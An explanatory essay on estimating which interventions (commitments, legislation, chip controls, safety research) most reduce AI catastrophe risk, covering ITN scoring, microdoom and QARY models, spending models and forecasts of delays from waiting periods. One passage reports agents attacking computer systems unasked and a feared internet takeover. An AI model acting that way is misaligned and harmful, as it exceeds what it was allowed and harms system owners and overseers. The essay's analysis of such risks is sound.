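# Estimating which interventions most reduce the risk of AI catastrophe

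## What does it mean to say that one intervention has more leverage than another?

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Those who want to make one less likely include researchers, charitable funders, officials and some AI company executives. They have limited money and time, and they disagree about how to use them. Some have tried to settle the disagreement by estimating how much a given amount of effort spent on each intervention would lower the probability of catastrophe, and comparing the estimates.

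Comparing the leverage of interventions makes sense only if actions can change the probability of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. On this view, the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

Suppose that a donor accepts this and has $1 million to spend. Broadly, four kinds of work are on offer.

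- The donor can fund groups that press AI companies for commitments, which are voluntary public promises about testing, security, pausing or disclosure. Anthropic made one in November 2026: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and thinks it far too small.
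- The donor can campaign for legislation. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar waiting period on frontier developers generally, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes this as a first step.
- The donor can support hardware controls: export limits, licensing, tracking and other restrictions on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on chip access and export controls, according to the commentary *Dario's Treebeard Problem*.
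- The donor can pay for technical safety research, for instance on ways of looking inside a model to see what it is actually doing.

An intervention's leverage is how much one more unit of effort reduces the probability of catastrophe. The unit may be a dollar, a year of someone's work or some measure of political effort, and these can't be freely exchanged for one another. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing careers, estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. A donor and a gifted researcher could therefore agree on every fact about the four options and still be right to choose different ones.

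### Marginal, average and counterfactual effects

Leverage is the effect of the next unit of effort, which is easily mistaken for the average effect of all the effort so far. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hundred safety researchers have together reduced the probability of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 10 per cent, an average effect of 0.05 percentage points each. Because they did the easier work first, a second hundred would reduce it by only one further point, or 0.01 points each. The donor needs this smaller number, the marginal effect. Dividing the field's past achievements by its past costs would overstate what the donor's money can do by a factor of five.

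The marginal figure may still be too high. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the donor's million pays for five of them and removes 0.05 points of risk. But if another funder would have hired three of the five anyway, the donor has added only two researchers and removed only 0.02 points relative to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. The donor's effect also includes whatever the other funder does with the money it has saved.

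*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) measures the value of an event as the change it makes relative to a status quo or salient alternative. It uses "contingency" for how much a result depends on the event. In the simplest case, contingency ranges from 0, if the event made no difference to how long the result lasted, to 1, if the result would not have existed without the event.

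Contingency is hardest to judge when many people are pushing for the same thing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed a delay to the company's training plans (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a campaign group had spent the autumn urging Anthropic to slow down, its counterfactual effect might be the whole delay, a few days of it or nothing.

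### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for estimating marginal effects is the ITN framework, which came out of charity evaluation. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for promising causes to fund, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio, and multiplying the three gives the estimate. The ratios below use the invented figures from above and a field of 100 researchers that costs $20 million a year.

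| Factor | Ratio | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | percentage points of risk removed, per 1% of the problem solved | 0.1 |
| Tractability | per cent of the problem solved, per 1% increase in resources | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | per cent increase in resources, per extra $1 million | 5 |

"Per cent of the problem solved" and "per cent increase in resources" each appear on the top of one ratio and the bottom of another, so both cancel. This leaves the risk removed per extra $1 million, which is 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.05 percentage points, the same answer as before. This equals 500 microdooms, where a microdoom is some safety researchers' term for a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe.

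The equation is true by definition, because the units cancel whatever the numbers are, so it is not evidence about the world. It is useful when we can't estimate the effect of the next million directly, because it breaks one very hard guess into three that may be easier.

80,000 Hours turns the ratios into scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that a user can add them instead of multiplying. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of a hundred, and it treats a gap of three points, about thirtyfold, as a close call. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones. "Malaria", for example, scores better than "global health" because it is one of the best parts of global health. The donor would meet the same distortion when comparing, say, "tracking smuggled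 chips" with "legislation".

The framework was designed for choosing between problems, such as malaria and climate change, but the donor is choosing between ways of working on one problem. Importance therefore separates the four options less, because they all aim at the same catastrophe (though each may affect a different part of the risk). Tractability may not separate them by much either. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) takes as a baseline a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 per cent chance, and Kwa thinks most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. If so, much of the ranking depends on neglectedness, that is, on how much others already spend.

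### Where the framework breaks down

All of this leans on diminishing returns, and in particular on the assumption that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the one before. The best argument for the assumption starts, oddly enough, from problems where returns do not diminish smoothly at all. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, considers a problem that yields nothing until spending reaches some threshold and is then completely solved. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, even to within a factor of ten. If it is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

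log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose that finding a reliable way to control advanced AI would cost between $10 million and $10 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance of finding it by the time $100 million has been spent is then one in three. If spending has reached z dollars without success, and y is the maximum possible cost, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is 1/(z × ln(y/z)). After $100 million without success, the next million has about a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding. After $1 billion, it has about a 0.04 per cent chance. So although the problem is solved only when spending reaches some threshold, not knowing the threshold means that each extra dollar adds a little to the expected chance of success. Cotton-Barratt applies this reasoning to one-off problems, mainly research questions but perhaps also attempts at political change, and later extended it to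 whole areas of work, including lobbying for a range of related policies.

The smoothing goes away when people know roughly where the threshold is. A bill that needs 51 votes and has 45 has changed nothing, and the effort that wins the last six is worth more than the effort that won the first six. *Against neglectedness* (2017) makes the general objection that the framework does not suit work that does little good until all of it is in place. In such cases the next dollar may do the most good in a crowded campaign and the least in a neglected one. MacAskill and colleagues agree that low existing effort counts in favour of a problem only where returns diminish. They suggest replacing neglectedness with the ratio of marginal to average progress, which they call "leverage", a narrower sense of the word than the one defined above. For the hundred researchers, this ratio would be one fifth.

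A second difficulty is that effort can matter much more in one case than in another with the same odds of success. The research group Forethought gives the example of a city council bill with an even chance of passing. Lobbying helps much more if the councillors are undecided than if the mayor has already settled the matter and the campaigner doesn't know which way. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, α. The gain in probability is then α × p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of success. This gain is largest at even odds, where it is 0.25α, and falls towards zero as p nears 0 or 1. Someone who thinks the chance of survival is either 99 per cent or 1 per cent, and considers both equally likely, will also give even odds, but the expected gain from their effort is only about 0.01α, twenty-five times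 less.

For AI, this means that a person's stated probability of catastrophe is a poor guide to how much that person can do about it. This matters less for ranking the four options against each other, unless they work in different scenarios. They might, since technical research may help most if the problem is moderately hard, while a law that halts development may be the only thing that helps if it is very hard.

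Some interventions do harm. A rule that slows only careful developers may let careless ones take the lead. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* supports pacing but adds that "a bad implementation can make things worse." According to the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, an online calculator for people weighing up a career, the biggest thing missing from its model is the possibility that safety research is net harmful. The three ratios can in principle be negative, but the logarithmic scores cannot represent an intervention that raises the risk, so a donor who relies on them assumes that every option helps at least a little.

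### Why nobody can observe leverage

A malaria charity can compare deaths in villages with and without bednets. But AI catastrophe can happen at most once, and if it doesn't, history looks the same whether or not the donor's million made a difference. Forethought defines the underlying chance of survival by imagining many copies of present-day civilisation, each altered too slightly for anyone to notice, and asking what share survive. Nobody can run these copies, and even someone who could would need nearly three million with the donation, and as many without it, to tell a 10 per cent risk from the 9.95 per cent the donor hopes for.

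Past results are a poor substitute. 80,000 Hours recommends ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis where the data exist, but says it is extremely hard in political advocacy, because circumstances keep changing, and in original research, because no one knows how long a discovery will take. Most of what the donor could fund falls into these two fields.

Estimates therefore have to use observable intermediate outcomes, such as a law passed or a technique adopted, as proxies for reduced risk. The first part of such an estimate is how much an effort contributes to the intermediate outcome. Evidence can inform this part, although it is hard to divide credit for a law among the many groups that worked for it. The second part is how much the intermediate outcome changes the probability of catastrophe, for which we lack evidence.

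The leverage of a waiting period depends on how long it delays superintelligence and how much that delay reduces the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a published model of AI progress to estimate the delay. They quote Amodei's claim that an extra year or two "could greatly reduce the risk" but don't judge it, arguing only that the rule would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Two people could accept the 126-day estimate and still disagree widely about how much the rule would reduce the risk.

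Strategists' most ambitious estimates put numbers on both parts and multiply them to get the risk removed per unit of effort, such as per career. These calculations can be very rough. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* opens by describing its own models as "extremely naive and simple". Other estimates cover only how many days or months an intervention would delay AI from reaching some dangerous level of capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that delay gives risk prevention time to keep up, so the value of a delay depends on how people use the time. Measuring only delay also misses the benefit of a good deal of technical research, which would lower the risk without delaying anything.

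The third approach is to ask experts directly which measures would help most. The other two approaches also use expert judgement, usually where data are lacking. For example, 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score. When a problem needs new techniques, it relies on judgement calls to score tractability, ideally informed by a survey of expert opinion.

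## How is the risk removed by one more career or one more dollar calculated?

One way to estimate how much risk another career removes is to plot the risk removed against the size of the safety workforce and take the slope at the present size. The microdoom models of 2023 began this way. Their author assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20 per cent, that 350 people worked on AI safety, and that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no workforce. Returns were assumed to diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the workforce removed the same amount of risk. On these inputs, one additional career averts 49 microdooms.

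A short formula reproduces the figure. If n people work on safety, the risk they remove is

R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000),

which is zero for one person and 20 points for 100,000. The slope is 0.20 / (n × ln(100,000)). At n = 350 that comes to 0.0000496, or just under 50 microdooms. The match depends on starting the curve from an almost empty field. If the 20 points lay entirely ahead, between 350 people and 100,000, the answer would be about 101.

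Because the curve starts from an empty field, it assigns 10.2 points of risk reduction to the first 350 people. Each doubling of the field is worth 1.2 points, so going from one researcher to two helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. Counted in doublings, 350 is about halfway from 1 to 100,000. Nobody had shown that the field had removed 10 points of risk by 2023. The 10.2 comes from the shape of the curve, so doubts about it also apply to the 49.

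The field has grown since. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses a count from September 2025 of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. With 1,100 people, the same curve gives 16 microdooms per extra career, a third of the original figure. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses people who do similar work elsewhere under another name. It may also soon be out of date. Research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, and if half of them stayed, the workforce would pass 2,000 and an extra career would avert fewer than 9 microdooms.

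The table shows how the answer moves when one input changes at a time.

| Inputs | Microdooms per extra career |
|---|---|
| Original: 350 people, ideal of 100,000, 20 points | 49 |
| 600 people (technical staff only, 2025) | 29 |
| 1,100 people (all staff, 2025) | 16 |
| 10,000 people | 1.7 |
| 350 people, ideal of 1 million | 41 |
| 350 people, 2 points instead of 20 | 5 |
| 350 people, straight line from there to 100,000 | 1 |

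The ideal size of the field, seemingly the most speculative input, has little effect on the result because only its logarithm enters the formula. The shape of the curve matters most. A straight line from 10.2 points at 350 people to 20 points at 100,000 has a slope of only one microdoom per person, about a fiftieth of the logarithmic estimate at the same field size. The author's own straight-line version, which spreads 10 points over the growth from 350 people to 10,000, gives 10 microdooms per person. Donors also apply the logarithmic rule to money. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) suggests that cost-effectiveness may scale with the inverse of the amount already invested.

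### Allowing for unequal researchers

A separate version of the 2023 model lets researchers differ in ability. It assumes that the 350 people together removed 10 percentage points of risk, and that a tenth of them account for 90 per cent of the effect. Each researcher then averts a mean of 286 microdooms, but the median researcher averts 31 and the one at the 90th percentile averts 269, so at least 90 per cent of them are below the mean.

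These are average effects. On the logarithmic curve, the marginal effect is the average divided by ln(n), where n is the number of people in the field. That is about a sixth of the average for 350 people and a seventh for 1,100. If an extra career at the 2025 headcount averts 16 microdooms on average, and newcomers vary as much as in the 2023 model, the median newcomer averts about 1.7. A median newcomer who read "31 microdooms" as a forecast of their own effect would overestimate it by a factor of about 18, even if the field really had removed 10 points of risk.

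### Later estimates, for careers and for dollars

The 2026 career calculator uses cumulative research effort instead of a headcount. It assumes that each doubling of all the research ever done lowers the risk by 5 per cent of its current level. The only basis found for this figure was a forum commenter's suggestion of 5 to 10 per cent. A student graduating in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before the forecast arrival of AI that would end the career. The calculator counts these as 1.7 full years, because junior researchers produce less, and adds them to an existing stock of roughly 15,000. It takes off a further 70 per cent for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job.

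With the default catastrophe risk of 0.75 per cent, these inputs give about 0.02 microdooms. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group the calculator cited as the source of that risk, pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. Using that figure raises the result to about 0.6 microdooms. The author now endorses the original result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other inputs are probably wrong too.

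If the risk is 25 per cent, a 5 per cent cut per doubling removes 1.25 percentage points, almost the same as the 1.2 points in the microdoom model. The two calculations therefore give similar figures for the productivity of the field, but their estimates for one career differ by a factor of more than twenty because the microdoom model leaves out short careers, junior productivity and replaceability.

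Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the work raises the risk. In the discussion of the calculator, its author suggested a simple adjustment, which was to assume a 90 per cent chance that doubling the staff cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 10 per cent. This would lower the expected reduction only from 10 per cent to 8. The commenter who had raised the problem was not much interested in the adjustment, and thought it more important for a newcomer to have a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it.

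For dollars, the most explicit estimate is NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a piece written some years before its publication for the charity evaluator SoGive. It models technical safety research from the top down:

- the field has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk;
- it contains between 300 and 10,000 people;
- each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year;
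- the average career so far has lasted three to seven years.

Dividing the total cost by the total reduction gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms. The median is about $27 million, so averting one microdoom costs about $270,000, and $1 million averts about four. This is again an average, and the next $1 million averts only about half a microdoom if returns are logarithmic and the field has 1,100 people.

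The mean cost in the same model is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median, because the cases in which the field has achieved almost nothing dominate the mean. Rethink Priorities (2023) met a similar problem in its model for comparing causes, where the extreme values of a few deeply uncertain parameters mostly determined the long-run value of reducing existential risk. A donor who sees only one summary figure from such a model should ask whether it is the mean or the median.

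SoGive's editors suspect that the field has removed more risk than NunoSempere estimates. The logarithmic curve implies the same, since it shows 1,100 people removing 12 points of risk, six times the top of NunoSempere's range. NunoSempere also worries that the estimate may be too high, because it counts only the good that safety work does. People from the same community were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the field's total effect could be negative.

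Few others have tried to estimate this. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of the risk that particular charities remove per dollar. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that the inputs would be largely made up, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the results, though he still thought such estimates were underrated. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, added that the estimates go out of date quickly, since a group that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value after an election. By April 2026 the funding platform Manifund had published one analysis, covering only people who make videos about AI safety. A website described in *Introducing Impact List* gives a cost per one-in-a-million change in AI risk, but its numbers add little here because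 language models produced most of them and the site does not separate marginal from average effects.

### Counting research years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, took a more cautious approach in 2023. It commissioned a model of field-building programmes, which recruit or train researchers or steer them towards safety. The model counts quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and does not estimate risk. One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

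Weights convert everyone else's work into this unit. A professor's hour counts as ten of a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness. Each participant's total is

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

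taken over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

In the model's simplest example, spending $100,000 reaches 100 scientists of average ability. Each switches from work with no relevance to safety to work with relevance 0.01 for 60 years. That produces 0.6 QARYs per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million. For comparison, paying $500,000 for one year of trojan research (relevance 10) by a scientist with ten times average ability produces 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 QARYs. The discount and other adjustments reduce this to 84, or about 170 per $1 million.

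| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| A university student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
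| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social comes out about 6,000 times more cost-effective than Atlas, almost entirely because it was cheaper. Atlas cost about 1,700 times as much as the social, an evening at a conference that cost about $15 a head. The social also produced three and a half times as many QARYs.

But the social's estimated benefit depends on the surprising assumption that each person who stayed for more than five minutes would go on to produce about half an extra research year. A reader who checked the code found that the average attendee's research became about a quarter more relevant, and asked where that figure came from. The modellers had asked practitioners what they believed the shifts would be, and acknowledge that this method isn't robust. If the true shift were a hundredth as large, the social would score 290 and fall below the prize.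 Scoring the social per $1 million is also misleading, because it cost $5,200 and nobody could hold 190 of them at the same conference.

The estimate also depends on when the research is done, especially for students. In the model, research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay, on the ground that early entrants shape a young field. One year of research today is then worth six years of research in eight years' time, about when a student halfway through a first degree would finish a doctorate. If each year's delay instead made research 20 per cent more valuable, because more advanced AI systems would be available to study, one year today would be worth only 0.23 of a year then. The choice between these assumptions changes the value of student programmes relative to professional ones by a factor of about 25, and the modellers say there is no consensus on it.

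None of this yet measures risk reduction. CAIS's modellers avoided converting QARYs into risk reduction because that would need strong assumptions about how research improves outcomes, whereas a programme can at least observe how many researchers it reaches and what they work on. A rough conversion shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. Suppose that a ten-year career amounts to 10 QARYs and averts 16 microdooms, so that each QARY averts 1.6. At the social's rate of QARYs per dollar, $1 million would then remove 4.6 percentage points of risk, and $3 million would remove more than the logarithmic curve credits to the whole field so far. If a typical safety career is instead worth 100 QARYs, because the work is ten times as relevant, each of these effects is ten times smaller. The QARY model provides no way to tell which conversion is right.

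### How much is worth spending in total?

Economists have come at the problem from the other end. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income a country should devote to lowering the risk, counting only the lives of people now alive. After a country has spent X years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk of extinction is

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^X].

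Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove at all, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 per cent over ten years and both φ and ξ at one half, so spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones values each life at $10 million, the figure that US agencies use when they write safety rules.

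At these values, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. The optimal share falls to 7.2 per cent if ξ, the effectiveness of spending, is only 0.2, because the money achieves less, and to 12.5 per cent if ξ is 0.8, because less money is needed. Jones has no measurement of ξ, and so ran 10 million simulations with values from 0 to 0.99, varying the other inputs as well. The optimal share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was small and hard to reduce. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones's practical conclusion is to spend at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

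However, the units in the baseline do not seem to match. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years totals 1.58 years' GDP, more than twice what complete success would be worth. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption instead of ten. Counting all ten years reduces the baseline recommendation to zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower of two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the recommendation is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. The model can therefore still justify a large budget, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline of 1 per cent or future generations are given some weight.

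A common objection to valuing a life at $10 million is that GiveWell's recommended charities save one for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so the same money could save about 2,000 times as many lives abroad, and with much more certainty. This is a good objection to using Jones's figure to guide a donor, but it is less relevant to Jones's own question of how much a government should pay if it already values its citizens' lives at $10 million when it regulates roads and air quality. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, defends the same approach. It argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the far future.

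A value of life is the wrong number for choosing between interventions, because it sets the most a donor should pay to save a life, and the donor wants the lowest price. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone who uses them all day, but that person has no reason to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

Jones's baseline cost per microdoom is more than 40,000 times NunoSempere's median. In that baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which works out to $12 billion per microdoom. Part of the gap is due to scale, since a field that spends perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year may still have cheap opportunities that would run out long before spending reached a trillion dollars. But Jones's curve has no cheap early stage. The first dollar reduces risk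 only about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar of the $31 trillion, whereas under logarithmic returns the earliest dollars would do far more than the average.

### Comparing research with laws and chip controls

The donor in the previous section can't use the QARY model to choose among the four kinds of work, because the model assigns no value to what politicians and lobbyists do. A campaign that secured an excellent law would score zero unless it also changed what researchers did.

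Jones's model can't rank the options either, because it lumps all spending together and gives it a single effectiveness. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari says the nature of the investment is unclear and points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Limits on chips certainly do. Their main cost may be the income lost by having less AI, not the budget of the agency that enforces them, and Jones's model takes income as given.

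The microdoom curve could compare technical research with non-technical work such as policy, but each would need its own curve. Suppose that each kind of work can remove at most 10 percentage points of risk and has an ideal workforce of 50,000. With the 2025 headcounts of 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, an extra technical career averts 15 microdooms and an extra non-technical one 18. The difference arises only because fewer people already do non-technical work. The result depends mainly on the maximum reductions the user assumes. If technical work could remove 15 points and non-technical work 5, the figures would be 23 and 9.

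Cost per basis point is the most adaptable of these measures because it applies to anything that changes the risk. To use it for a law, the donor has to estimate each step between the money and the outcome. If a $10 million campaign raises the chance of a law by 2 percentage points, and the law would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, the campaign averts 200 microdooms, or 20 per $1 million. That is five times NunoSempere's median for technical research. If the law would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point, the campaign averts 2 per $1 million, which is less than the research. Both figures treat the law and the research as independent, which they may not be. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who replied to Trazzi, thinks only conditional estimates of this kind could be useful, ones that estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under a stated set of assumptions about AI.

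## How much time would pauses, waiting periods and compute limits buy?

A law that slows AI development lowers the risk by adding time, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much time each proposal would add. Supporters call such slowing "pacing". The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warn that once AI automates AI research, it may improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who also signed, added that companies should start designing those tools voluntarily. The signatories don't say how large a slowdown they have in mind.

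Amodei has since written two essays on the subject. In the first, from September 2026, he argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits for companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

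In his second essay, published in November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He also announced Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to its next big training run.

### From a policy to a delay

Most published delay estimates come from one simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It follows a leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over the company's coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the modellers' term for the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher and can automate AI research completely. In the third, automated researchers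 build better automated researchers. The main milestone in this stage is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so can do nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence comes later. Forecasters call the whole progression "takeoff".

The main inputs are:

- the compute, or processing power, available for training models and running experiments;
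- the amount of human research labour;
- how far AI has automated coding, and how much this speeds up research;
- how good AI's research taste is, and how quickly it improves;
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. In the simulation, this loop can speed up without more compute if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. Otherwise, it may stall until the company gets more chips. Better coding helps less as takeoff goes on, because researchers can soon write experiments faster than they can run them.

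To estimate a delay, a forecaster changes an input, runs the simulation again and compares the dates. A compute limit means fewer experiments, fewer automated researchers and smaller training runs. A waiting period doesn't change the amount of compute, but it makes researchers work with an older model.

A toy calculation, much simpler than the simulation, shows how a waiting period works. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model helping with it, and that with no rule in force both double every 90 days. Under a waiting period of w days, the helper is w days out of date. If capability now doubles every T days, the helper has only 2^(−w/T) of the newest model's capability, and research slows by the same factor. So

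T = 90 × 2^(w/T).

A 14-day wait lengthens each doubling from 90 days to 99, a 60-day wait to 125 and a 90-day wait to 140. The delay adds up with every doubling, so a rule that begins early in takeoff postpones late milestones more than early ones. Longer waits add slightly less delay per day of waiting, because when progress is slower, the newest model is not as far ahead of the one in use.

### The measures on one scale

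Lifland used the full simulation to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five. The 14-day version would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, although for now the company calls it an experiment. Gould and Bostock used the same simulation and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a much stricter measure that would let AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable.

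| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | TED-AI | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | SAR | 2 months | Lifland |
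| 60- to 90-day waiting period | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on capabilities compute | intelligence explosion | about 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic's six-week delay achieves the least by a wide margin. The company postponed one pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, while the rest of its research continued. In most runs of the simulation, better software contributes more to progress than extra computing power, and researchers can keep improving the software with the models they already have. When the postponed run starts in January, it will benefit from any improvements they have made by then.

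On a simple view, the company loses only six weeks of the new model's help. If the new model would make research faster than the old one does by a fraction s, the loss is 42 × s/(1 + s) days. A loss of two or three days would mean a speedup of only 5 to 8 per cent. Lifland thinks that the simulation slightly underestimates this delay. But a delay at one company postpones the world's first dangerous system only if no rival builds one in the meantime.

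*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the same six weeks as "very substantial". He was comparing them with the gaps between competitors. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks. A measure can therefore set a company back a great deal and still give the world very little extra time. Anthropic's main purpose was to improve the alignment of its next model (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The table does not count the benefits of any of this.

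### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They assume, generously by Lifland's own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by deploying a series of small improvements, each too minor to trigger it.

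*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a design that would make this harder. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90. The wait would apply to any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger it. Training could continue during the wait.

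Gould and Bostock's results agree well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same simulation. Its makers say only some of its inputs have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. The TED-AI dates also depend on inferring AI's general abilities from its research ability, a step the makers describe as very rough.

The simulation's recent record is poor, too. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* revised the method for estimating when coding will be automated, giving weight to AI revenue and to how much AI speeds up software engineers. Less than three months later, a report by the evaluation organisation METR led the forecasters to conclude that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance,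 according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

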